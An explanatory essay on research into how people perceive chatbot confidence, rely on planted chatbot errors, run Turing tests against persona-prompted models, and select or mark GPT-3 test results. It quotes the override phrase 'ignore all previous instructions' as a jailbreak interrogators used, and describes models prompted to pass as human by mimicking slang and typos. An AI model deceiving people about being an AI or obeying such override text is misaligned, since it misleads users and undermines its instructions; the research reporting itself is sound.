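Wording is only one source of apparent confidence, and Colombatto and Fleming removed it altogether. In their first experiment, 113 people watched an agent decide which of two squares of random black and white dots contained a faint striped patch. After each choice, they rated how confident the agent had seemed, from 0 to 100. The experimenters sometimes described the agent as another participant and sometimes as a robot, but they generated its behaviour in the same way in both cases, using data from people who had done the task.

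Observers thought an agent was more confident when it answered quickly. They also rated its confidence higher when it was right (55 on average) than when it was wrong (45). For the same performance, they rated the robot as more confident than the person (54 versus 46), and judged it more competent and more trustworthy.

The other experiments looked for the limits of this gap.

| What observers watched | Confidence seen in the machine | Confidence seen in the person |
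|---|---|---|
| Finding the patch, human-like behaviour, "robot" | 54 | 46 |
| Finding the patch, faster and more uniform behaviour, "robot" | 64 | 52 |
| The same, described as a "computer algorithm" without a picture | 57 | 48 |
| Choosing which of two countries has more (or fewer) people | 63 | 59 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | No significant difference overall | No significant difference overall |

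In a further experiment, participants made their own choices about the patch and then received advice. When the adviser disagreed, participants changed their minds 30% of the time, more often for an algorithm than for a person.

Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people came to the task believing that machines are good at spotting patterns and less good at reading faces. To test this, they had 57 people watch two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Then, without telling the participants, they made both algorithms right 65% of the time. Participants still rated the previously better algorithm as more confident, 59 versus 55.

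This is a small carry-over from a large difference in past accuracy, and it isn't obviously irrational. Someone who has seen one algorithm do better has reason to expect it to keep doing better, and people who believe computers are good at detecting patterns in images are right about many computers. The gap between robot and person was also largest at the start of a block and shrank as observers saw more choices, so they were learning. But observers of a chatbot often don't find out whether it was right, and without that feedback their first impression can last a long time.

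None of these agents was a chatbot, and participants rated how sure the agents seemed, not how likely they were to be right. The experiments show that a label and a response time can create an impression of confidence without any words. Colombatto told HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* that most AI systems lack the voices, faces and postures that people also use to show confidence. A text chatbot gives the reader fewer cues, so each remaining cue may have more influence.

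People don't always favour the machine, though. In an experiment on science communication, readers trusted a scientist more than a chatbot. The two results are compatible if people compare how skilled they presume each source to be at the task. They would expect a scientist to be skilled at talking about science, but would have no reason to expect special skill from an anonymous participant looking at dots.

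When chatbots state their confidence in words, the effect on readers varies. In a small experiment at Aalborg University, 24 people read answers that sounded either certain or uncertain and in which the chatbot called itself either "I" or "the system". Confident answers made the chatbot seem more competent, and participants more often chose it as their main source of information. But some reacted against answers that sounded too sure, especially when the chatbot could not back them up. "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately," one said. Others found hesitant answers more honest.

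A much larger study, Kellij and Kerstholt's *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* (2025), tested 606 people and found that neither human-like wording nor a statement of uncertainty significantly changed their trust. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, "I am not sure" greatly reduced readers' confidence. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely a particular answer was to be right, so a phrase about that answer was relevant. Trust in a chatbot is a broader attitude, which one hedged sentence may not change.

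### Friendliness and hesitation

Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you* describes an experiment in which S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State and his colleague Liao tested whether a friendly manner makes people trust a chatbot more. The 477 participants used one of two versions of a fake AI health assistant, which gave some false information, including a claim that ginger could outperform chemotherapy. One version made small talk, remembered details about the participants and typed its replies out gradually, as a person would. The other was impersonal and replied at once. People trusted the friendlier version more, even when its information was false.

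Sundar argues that people normally assume machines are too rigid to make the judgements a person can, and that a conversational manner suppresses this assumption. This fits the result, but the friendly version differed from the flat one in at least three ways, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered. It does suggest that speed doesn't affect people's judgements in a simple way. Colombatto and Fleming's observers saw quick answers as confident, but people in this experiment trusted the slower chatbot more. Gradual typing may look like a person at work, or the small talk may have outweighed the delay.

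Politeness can also have the opposite effect. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and a chatbot to help with it. They found that people with a polite chatbot were less susceptible to its errors. Politeness differs slightly from warmth. A polite adviser may make people feel freer to disagree, while a chatty one may make disagreement feel rude, although neither experiment tested this directly.

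Researchers can also vary fluency in speech. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025), 56 people did a task with a voice agent that either spoke smoothly or hesitated, and rated its competence and dependability before and after. The smooth agent's ratings fell over the task. The hesitant agent's ratings did not change, so it would be wrong to say that hesitating made it seem more competent. Smooth speech may have raised expectations that the agent then failed to meet. If so, fluency may raise people's opinion of a system only at first, and a study that collects ratings after one short reply would not measure the later drop.

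### From believing to acting

Blanchard, Garvey and O’Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, find that studies often confuse scepticism (recognising that a response is wrong or may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (using it in a decision). Ratings of trust measure none of the three very well. People may check an answer even when they believe it, and someone who gives a chatbot 3 out of 5 for trustworthiness may still follow it every time because that is quicker than thinking the question through.

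Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) measured how much people relied on a chatbot when solving puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult the chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly.

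When participants consulted the chatbot, they followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time and its right answers about 93% of the time. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong.

Participants accepted 93% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. They were only 1.16 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so their acceptance was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. Rejection was better evidence, because they were nearly three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Participants had some ability to catch errors, but they rejected only one wrong answer in five.

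The 80% covers only the times people chose to consult the chatbot, and those who were sure of their own answer may not have done so. If the chatbot gave the tempting wrong answer to a puzzle, it confirmed what many participants already thought, and some would have made the same mistake without it. The comparison with people who had no chatbot is therefore a better measure of harm, and it shows that the wrong answers did some.

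Access to a chatbot may also make people less likely to say "I don't know". Dumitrescu (2026), in *Chatboturile AI au un efect periculos, dar pe care nici nu-l realizăm*, describes a study by Capraro and colleagues in Milan, Paris and Rome. The share of "I don't know" answers reportedly fell from 44% to 3% when people had a chatbot available.

That fall could be good or bad, depending on how many of the new answers were correct. People who look something up in an encyclopaedia also stop saying "I don't know", and rightly. Suppose, with invented figures, that 41 people in 100 switch from "I don't know" to an answer. If 38 of them are right, the chatbot has mostly informed them. If only 10 are right, the other 31 have gone from correctly saying they didn't know to giving a wrong answer, and they may not know it is wrong.

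### What a deliberately faulty chatbot can show

Shaw and Nave, like Liao and Sundar, made their chatbot give wrong answers on purpose. Current systems make too few mistakes on simple questions for researchers to rely on natural ones, and the mistakes they do make tend to be on hard questions, which people would struggle with anyway. Researchers who assign errors at random can be sure that a difference in behaviour comes from the error, so the method is a good way to study how people respond to wrong answers.

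An experiment that sets the chatbot's error rate can't show how often chatbots mislead people in daily life. It can also make a sensible habit look foolish. For example, a woman who can answer 60% of certain questions herself will be right 95% of the time if she always follows a chatbot that gets 95% right. If an experimenter makes the chatbot wrong on half the questions without telling her, the same habit gives her 50%, which is worse than she would do alone.

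Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. A claim that ginger works better than chemotherapy is easier to doubt than a slightly wrong dose, so people may do worse with real errors than with invented ones. They may also do better with real errors, because real chatbots sometimes reply that they don't have an answer, whereas an experimenter can instruct a chatbot not to.

Excessive reliance is clearest when people can learn how often a chatbot is wrong. It is hard to defend following a chatbot after seeing it get five of the last ten questions wrong. Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and gave them feedback after each question. These participants overruled more of the wrong answers, but the general pattern of reliance remained.

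### Warnings, labels and checking

A useful warning has to lower people's belief in false content more than their belief in true content, because people who distrust everything also reject correct answers. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested a warning with 419 people, who read content that was genuine, slightly wrong or badly wrong. The warning lowered their accuracy ratings for both kinds of wrong content and left their ratings of the genuine content about the same.

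The result counts against a strong version of the epistemia thesis. If plausibility had fully replaced evaluation, a general warning would have lowered all the ratings together, because it didn't identify which items were false. Instead, the warning seems to have made people use what they already knew, so it would not help a reader who knows nothing about the subject. The effect of a warning in a single session also may not last. Chatbots commonly display a standing notice that they can make mistakes, and people who see it every day may stop reading it.

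In Liao and Sundar's experiment, seeing a button that invited people to check a claim had almost no effect, but people who clicked it and looked at the evidence trusted the chatbot much less and found its information less credible. Given a free choice, half of the participants clicked. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the button might do less for the other half even if they used it. The claims in the experiment were false, so the drop in trust was the right response. A full test would also include true claims and see whether checking raised people's confidence in them.

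Labels that show how certain a system is, or where its information comes from, have modest effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, confidence and source labels scored best among several designs for perceived accuracy and trust, but the designs differed little. Their effects mostly disappeared once participants learned which responses were correct. A high trust score is also an odd goal for these labels, because they should lower trust in wrong answers.

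Steyvers and colleagues examined a more direct remedy, which is to match the chatbot's wording to its internal confidence. They reanalysed only those ratings from their second experiment in which the two happened to match, with "I am not sure" on low-confidence answers and "I am sure" on high-confidence ones. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. However, the researchers selected these ratings afterwards and did not show anyone a chatbot that always spoke this way. Such a chatbot might improve readers' estimates further, as people learned that its hedges reflected low confidence.

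The remedy depends on the model's confidence matching its accuracy reasonably well, as it did for these models. It also did not improve the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Participants could learn from better wording that an answer was doubtful, but they had no better answer of their own and could not look one up during the experiment.

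## What people ask when they question a machine

People who try out a chatbot choose their own questions, whereas in experiments on reliance the researcher chooses them. Each of these people is therefore designing a small test, usually without thinking of it as one. Psychologists were studying how people choose questions long before chatbots existed.

### Tests that expect a yes

In 1960 Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, the students proposed other sets of three numbers and gave their reasons, and Wason said whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

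A typical student supposed that each number had to be two more than the last, and tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. Wason said after each one that it fitted his rule, and the student announced the guess. It was wrong, because Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only 6 of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement.

All four of the student's sets fit both rules, so the four yes answers gave no reason to prefer one rule to the other. The set 2, 4, 7 would have distinguished them, because it breaks the student's rule but fits Wason's.

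Psychologists came to call this confirmation bias. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987) gives a kinder account. Klayman and Ha argue that people follow a positive test strategy, examining cases where they expect the answer to be yes. Such a test can still prove them wrong if the answer is no. That could not happen in Wason's puzzle, because the real rule was that the numbers go up, and any three numbers that go up by two fit it. If Wason's rule had been "even numbers that go up by two", the same student would have discovered the mistake by trying 1, 3, 5.

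Positive tests work well when the thing people are looking for is rare. Suppose that 10 of a city's 100 restaurants are excellent, and that a visitor has a theory that picks out 10 restaurants, 6 of them excellent. If she eats at one of her 10 picks, she has a 4 in 10 chance of finding a mistake in her theory. If she eats at one of the other 90, her chance is only 4 in 90. More generally, suppose the theory picks out a share *p* of all cases, the truth covers an equal share, and a share *d* of all cases fits the theory but not the truth. An equal share *d* must then fit the truth but not the theory, so the chances of exposing a mistake are:

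positive test: d / p
negative test: d / (1 − p)

The positive test is better whenever *p* is below one half. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, a later paper on Wason's puzzle, agrees that most people collect examples of a favourite rule without considering others, but adds that people can solve the puzzle without trying to disprove anything.

A user who thinks a chatbot knows medicine might ask it what insulin does, what causes asthma and why doctors limit antibiotics. A system with medical knowledge would answer all three well, but so would one that could only restate popular health articles, so the user has the same problem as the student who tried 8, 10, 12. A better question would be how to adjust the dose of one drug for a patient with weak kidneys who takes two others. This is also a positive test, because the user expects a good answer if the chatbot knows medicine, but a system without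 that knowledge would probably get it wrong.

Sceptics can make the same mistake. Someone who believes that chatbots can't reason may try only riddles that chatbots have failed before, which published lists of failed prompts encourage. Each failure is consistent with that belief, but also with the system reasoning well except on riddles of that kind.

People tend to ask more revealing questions when they have two specific possibilities to tell apart. In a Turing test, the interrogator knows that the hidden party may be a person or a machine, so transcripts of these tests are a good record of what people ask when they have a reason to ask good questions.

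### From Turing's game to the Loebner contests

Turing adapted his test from a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing proposed giving the man's part to a machine. He predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

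Turing imagined some of the questions. The interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness replies that it never could write poetry. When asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105621, which is 100 too low. An immediate, correct answer would have revealed that the witness was a machine.

The American businessman Hugh Loebner sponsored the first formal contest in 1991. Discover (1992) reported that the organisers limited each conversation to a single subject because no program could cope with free-ranging talk. They offered $1,500 a year for the best program and $100,000 for a future winner of an unrestricted test.

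In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (1993) argued that the contest had no clear purpose, that its design ruled out any useful result, and that the technology was not ready for it. The winning program's subject was "whimsical conversation", in which almost any reply is acceptable. After the contest, Shieber discussed with the program's author which questions would have exposed it. Every suggestion broke the rules, so the judges could ask only the kind of question that the program had a chance of answering.

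Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that people had discussed Turing's test for decades without anyone trying it, and that trying it was worthwhile in itself. In 1995 the organisers lifted the restriction, so judges could ask trick questions and type gibberish.

In the first contest, some judges also made the opposite error and took a hidden human for a program. She had answered questions about Shakespeare, and one judge explained that no human being would know that much about Shakespeare. Researchers call this common error the confederate effect, because the contests called the hidden humans confederates. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test in which each participant talked to one partner for five minutes and then decided whether it was human. Participants judged GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to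 be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% of the time, and real people only 67% of the time.

Judges make both kinds of error because of their beliefs about machines. A computer scientist at the University of Rochester observes in lecture notes that joking and frivolous replies easily fool ordinary judges, who expect computers to be literal-minded. The same expectation made the Shakespeare expert look like a machine, because her answers were full and serious.

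### The San Diego experiments

The strongest evidence comes from experiments at the University of California, San Diego, which Jones and Bergen first reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their fuller version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a longer test. Each interrogator talked to a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then chose which was the human. This is harder for the machine than a one-on-one conversation because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is human.

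The participants were 126 undergraduates at the university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Rounds lasted up to five minutes and typically contained eight messages. The machines delayed each reply according to its length so that their speed would not reveal them as machines.

The main systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The basic prompt explained that the model was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, and included a few useful facts such as recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to play a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA served as a check on the interrogators, because their failure to spot a modern model would mean little if they could not spot even ELIZA.

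The table gives the share of rounds in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
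| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which suggests that they noticed differences between it and the people but misinterpreted them. If they had noticed no difference, they would have picked it about half the time. Reversing every verdict would have raised their accuracy from 27% to 73%. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human, and real people vary in how well they match it. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

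The longer experiment addressed the complaint that five minutes is too short. It had 205 new participants, nobody could end a round early, and each conversation had about 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators became slightly better at spotting ELIZA but still could not reliably spot the two modern models.

In 61% of the five-minute games, the interrogators made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19%, they asked the witness outright whether it was human. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

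Most of these are positive tests. A good answer to a question about the weekend fits the idea that the witness is a person, but a model can also write one because it has learned from a vast number of accounts of people's weekends. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least successful. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions ("ignore all previous instructions"). A person would probably respond with confusion or a joke, and the models were apparently less good at this. But few interrogators tried these methods, and because the experiment did not assign questions at random, those who did may simply have been better at the game.

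The interrogators' reasons for their verdicts follow the same pattern. They most often mentioned the witness's writing style, such as a typo, or how the conversation flowed. Verdicts were more accurate when they were based on how a witness handled questions or on something the witness did not know. One interrogator correctly picked the person because that witness didn't know something any AI would know. Interrogators who said they knew a lot about language models, or who used chatbots often, were no better at the task.

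### Slang, typos and length

Judges who rely on style can do worse than chance. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from, and spoken Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. They also described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt, rather than writing a persona themselves. It suggested instructions to write casually, hesitate now and then and avoid lists.

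In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, judges finally picked the right witness 17 times and the wrong one 16 times, and were undecided 3 times. The sample is so small that judges with a true accuracy of 60% could easily have produced these results. The study also didn't include a weak machine like ELIZA to check whether the judges could spot one.

The judges' round-by-round reasons are better evidence. In 23 rounds they took colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. In one answer, which had a missing comma and a Finnish equivalent of "gonna", the advice was not to worry so much about what others think. In the other, it was to take up exercise earlier and buy Bitcoin at 18. The judge wrongly judged the first to be the human's because of its style. Judges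 did somewhat better when they asked about a witness's memories and tastes or probed for known weaknesses of language models.

The judges' method works well when the subjects are all people. Segersven and Henttonen report that in earlier Finnish experiments, in which people pretended to belong to a group, language was the most accurate clue because outsiders got the local way of talking slightly wrong. ChatGPT 5.2 did not make that mistake, and the judges' belief that machines write stiffly was out of date.

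The problem is older than current chatbots. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or an AI had written profiles for dating, job-seeking and renting out a home. They were right about half the time, as if guessing. They tended to think a profile was human if it used "I", contractions such as "it's", or stories about family. When the researchers selected AI profiles with these features, people judged them human more often than they did human-written profiles.

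Other researchers changed the clues directly. In *A moral Turing test*, people judged who had written answers to moral dilemmas, and they were worse at recognising a model's answers after another model had shortened them and added typos. Judgements based on length and spelling therefore depend on whether anyone has edited the answers to hide those clues.

This helps explain a more encouraging result from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, in Germany. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) reports that ten people read short self-descriptions by humans and by seven chatbots, and correctly identified whether a human or a chatbot had written each one about 83% of the time. Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟* adds that humans wrote half of the 140 texts, and that the chatbots included older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Six models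 given the same task were right 67% of the time.

The human judges had noticed that the chatbots' texts were longer, stiffer and more technical. They did worse when the researchers matched the texts for length, so part of their success came from a clue that one line in a prompt can remove. Segersven and Henttonen's prompt, for example, told the model to write about as much as the human witness had. The 83% fairly measures how well those ten people could recognise chatbots answering in their usual style, but it would be a poor guide to how well they could recognise a chatbot prompted to pass as human.

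People can also mistake quality for a sign of human authorship. Deena Weisberg and Sydney Sears of Villanova University gave people pairs of short stories, one by a published author and one by ChatGPT. Readers picked out the AI's story about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in another, according to TVN24's *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi*. Readers generally liked the AI stories better. The researchers suspect that readers assumed good fiction requires human experience and so concluded that a human had written the better story, according to cash.ch's *ChatGPT schreibt für viele die fesselnderen Kurzgeschichten*. These readers credited the AI with too little ability because they attributed its work to a human.

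Readers who knew AI tools well did better with the stories, unlike the experienced chatbot users in San Diego. This may be because regular users learn a chatbot's default phrasing, which a persona prompt suppresses.

### Passing for human and having an ability

The San Diego results show that GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in a short chat. People readily conclude from this that it could also do algebra and give sound legal advice, though those are separate abilities.

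Turing argued that an interrogator may ask about anything, so if no question separates the machine from the person, it seems unfair to call only the person intelligent. Jones and Bergen add that a machine in the three-party test competes with a real human. Tricks of style might make the machine plausible, but the human is plausible too, so they doubt that tricks alone could win half the time. Segersven and Henttonen point to how hard it is for people to pass as members of another group. In an earlier experiment, even the children of Somali immigrants, who had grown up in Finland, had trouble passing as majority Finns. On this view, a model that passes has shown a good deal of cultural knowledge.

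Inferring a model's abilities from a conversation is sound for abilities the conversation uses. A model that chats convincingly in Finnish for an hour can write colloquial Finnish. The inference is much weaker for abilities that nobody tested, and few interrogators in San Diego asked about mathematics.

The pass rates are a poor guide to other abilities. GPT-4o could write working programs and explain calculus, but under the basic prompt it passed 21% of the time, compared with 23% for ELIZA, so a single win would not have helped anyone guess which of the two knew calculus. A different prompt doubled GPT-4.5's pass rate without teaching it any mathematics. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

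In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out for themselves how to do so. The Finnish experiment suggests that this no longer holds, or at least not for every model, since ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own instructions.

The philosopher Ned Block made a more basic objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length and looks up its next line. He argued that it would pass the Turing test with the intelligence of a toaster. The number of conversations is far too large to store, so no such machine could exist, and Block's example does not make a real machine that passes any less likely to be capable. His example also concerns how a machine produces its answers. If ability means reliable success across a range of cases, Block's machine would be able to converse,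 up to the length of its stored conversations.

In practice, sounding human and being right can conflict. The Decoder's *Making AI sound human comes at the cost of meaning, researchers show* describes University of Zurich research in which attempts to make a model's text more natural often made it less accurate. A program trained to tell the models' text from people's was still right 70 to 80% of the time, so differences can remain even when people don't notice them.

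Failing the test is even weaker evidence about a model's ability than passing it. A model can fail because it admits that it is an AI, answers too fast or knows too much about Shakespeare, and none of these shows that it lacks a useful ability. In Turing's imagined exchange, the machine's wrong answer to an addition problem, 105621, helps it to pass, while the correct answer, 105721, might expose it even though anyone who needed the sum would prefer it.

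## How the choice and marking of examples skews a test

Someone who asks a machine good questions can still mislead people by choosing which answers to publish and which to count as right. A dispute over GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows how much these choices matter. The critics who began the dispute published every answer they got, so anyone can check their choices.

### Six failures from a list of 157 results

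Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave GPT-3 the openings of short stories to continue. In one story, someone with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half. Their August 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, printed six such failures and linked to a full list.

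Marcus and Davis (2020) gave all 157 results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, marking 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. Readers could not have told from the six examples in their magazine article that GPT-3 had succeeded about as often as it had failed. Marcus and Davis explained in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that the magazine had limited the article to 2,000 words.

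If GPT-3 had passed 90% of the 157 tests, it would still have failed about 16, more than the six failures the article printed. Finding six failures to print was therefore about as likely with a good system as with a poor one (a likelihood ratio near 1). The six examples prove that GPT-3 could make such mistakes, which is enough to support the article's warning against trusting it for advice. They don't show how often it made them, and they are weak support for the larger claim that GPT-3 learned "correlations between words, and nothing more".

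The full list was also biased toward hard prompts. Marcus and Davis had designed the prompts to be difficult, and had tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They discarded every prompt the game handled reasonably and kept no record of those. They wrote that their totals were "essentially meaningless" for this reason, and asked researchers not to use the list to measure progress.

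One blogger agreed about the totals but thought the screening also made the individual results misleading, since the game might have handled a hundred prompts well for every failure on the list. If the game had failed 80 prompts, Marcus and Davis would have ended up with 80 whether they had tried 100 or 1,000, and readers could not have told which.

The blogger also pointed out that if the game and GPT-3 had behaved identically, every result on the list would have been a failure, but nearly half were successes. Either the two systems differed considerably, or a prompt that failed on one attempt often succeeded on another.

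### Why some failures disappear by themselves

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander ran the six printed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported in *My Bet* that it got four right. He gave half a point for a story about a lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit, and none for a story in which Penny advises against buying Jack a top because he already has one, and GPT-3 had her add, "He will like a bottom." Alexander also reran nine prompts that the earlier GPT-2 had failed, and judged five to seven right. He did not think this proved Marcus wrong about what such models lack, but he noticed that each published failure seemed to disappear within a year or two.

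Some of the failures might have disappeared without a new model. GPT-3 usually picks its words partly at random, so it can pass a prompt on one run and fail it on the next. A collection of failures will therefore include some prompts that the model usually passes, and it will pass many of these next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is also why the pupils with the lowest marks in a class tend to do better on the next test, even with no teaching in between.

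The size of the effect depends on how the model's chances vary between prompts. If *p* is the chance that an unchanged model passes a particular prompt, then:

chance that a past failure passes next time = average of p × (1 − p) / average of (1 − p)

The denominator is the share of prompts the model fails on the first run. The numerator is the share it fails on the first run and passes on the second. The table applies the formula to three imaginary models, none of which changed between runs.

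| How the model does on the prompts | Chance that a past failure passes | Average number "fixed" out of six | Chance of four or more "fixed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every prompt half the time | 50% | 3 | 34% |
| Passes half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time | 18% | About 1 | About 1% |
| Always passes some prompts and always fails the others | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Alexander's four successes would be unremarkable for the model in the top row, but strong evidence of a change for either of the others. To interpret his result, we need to know how much GPT-3's answers varied in 2020.

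The 2020 list gives some idea of how many failures an unchanged model would appear to fix, because Marcus and Davis ran most of their prompts at two "temperature" settings. At a temperature of 0, GPT-3 always picks the most probable word. At 0.7, it sometimes picks a less probable one. They recorded 67 failures on prompts run at both settings, and in 22 of these cases GPT-3 succeeded at the other setting. Changing a setting on the same model "fixed" a third of the failures. At that rate, an unchanged model would fix two failures in six on average, and four or more about one time in ten. This is only a rough guide, since GPT-3 did better overall at one setting than at the other.

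GPT-3 had already passed two of the six tests that the article printed as failures in 2020. At the other setting, it said that the people with the wide table would have to take it apart, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a success. They also passed one of its two continuations of a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, but the article printed the other, which changed the subject to the founding of a cremation association. Alexander counted both stories among his four fixes.

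His other two fixes are better evidence of progress. GPT-3 had failed the grape juice story in all four of its runs in 2020, although two of those prompts were missing a word. It had also failed its only run of a question about where someone's clothes were after being left at the dry cleaner's, replying, "I have a lot of clothes."

### Running the whole list again

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, replied that the success on six questions might have been a fluke. He and Davis also objected that Alexander had retested only failures. A prompt that has already failed can only stay the same or improve, so Alexander could not have found anything the new version did worse. They pointed out that GPT-3 had correctly answered in 2020 that six frogs on a log become seven if two leave and three join, while the 2022 version answered five.

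The objection was correct, but Marcus and Davis's own screening skewed the test the other way. They discarded prompts that AI Dungeon had handled well, which made it harder to find things that GPT-3 did well.

In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran 80 prompts, nearly the whole list, to look for changes in both directions. They marked 40 as successes, 32 as failures and 8 as flawed. The new version gave far fewer bizarre answers, but the success rate rose only from 45% to 50%, and they concluded that the improvement was slight.

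This rerun was too small to show that. The usual margin of error for a difference between two success rates is:

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 157 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 80) ≈ 0.13

The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so a measured rise of 5 points is compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 to a rise of about 18. Reducing the margin to 5 points would have taken about 770 results from each year. The formula also assumes independent results, which these were not, because the same prompts appear in both years and usually twice in 2020.

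Another problem is that Davis and Marcus ran the 2022 prompts only at a temperature of 0.7 but compared the results with the combined figure for both temperature settings in 2020, and the comparison comes out differently when those settings are separated.

| Year and temperature | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, temperature 0 | 48 of 82 | 59% |
| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 23 of 75 | 31% |
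| 2020, both together | 71 of 157 | 45% |
| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 40 of 80 | 50% |

At the same temperature, the success rate rose by 19 points, give or take about 15, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing the 2022 results with those at temperature 0 would instead show a fall of 9 points. The comparison at the same temperature is fairer, although some other settings differed between the years. It suggests that GPT-3 had improved more than Davis and Marcus thought, at least when it picked its words partly at random.

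Davis had published another set of results around the same time, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), and described it as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". It left out about ten runs of a story about two children and a cat in which GPT-3 had given the right answer. Readers who know this can allow for it, as they can with the AI Dungeon screening. Most people who post screenshots of clever or foolish answers online don't mention the attempts they left out, so readers can't allow for them.

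### How much depends on the marker

All these figures depend on what the testers counted as a success. In one of the 2020 stories, four children on a camping trip have a leaking tent, and a bear comes and goes. The system had to say what the children still had to deal with. Marcus and Davis tried two versions of the story, each at two settings, and all four continuations sensibly mentioned the leak. Each then added an odd remark, for example that the story was a metaphor or that the children were like people. Marcus and Davis marked the four continuations as a success, flawed, a success and a failure.

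In another story, Tessa is on her way to adopt a dog when she meets a friend who has to give up her own dog because Katie is allergic to it. In 2020, neither of GPT-3's two answers had Tessa ask for the dog, and Marcus and Davis marked both as flawed because asking for it was the obvious thing to do. In 2022, GPT-3 had Tessa adopt the dog but added that the dog and Katie had been best friends ever since, and they marked this answer as a failure. The new answer solved the problem that the old ones had missed, yet it received a lower mark because of a mistake in its last sentence. Many of the 2022 answers were also longer, which gave them more room for such mistakes.

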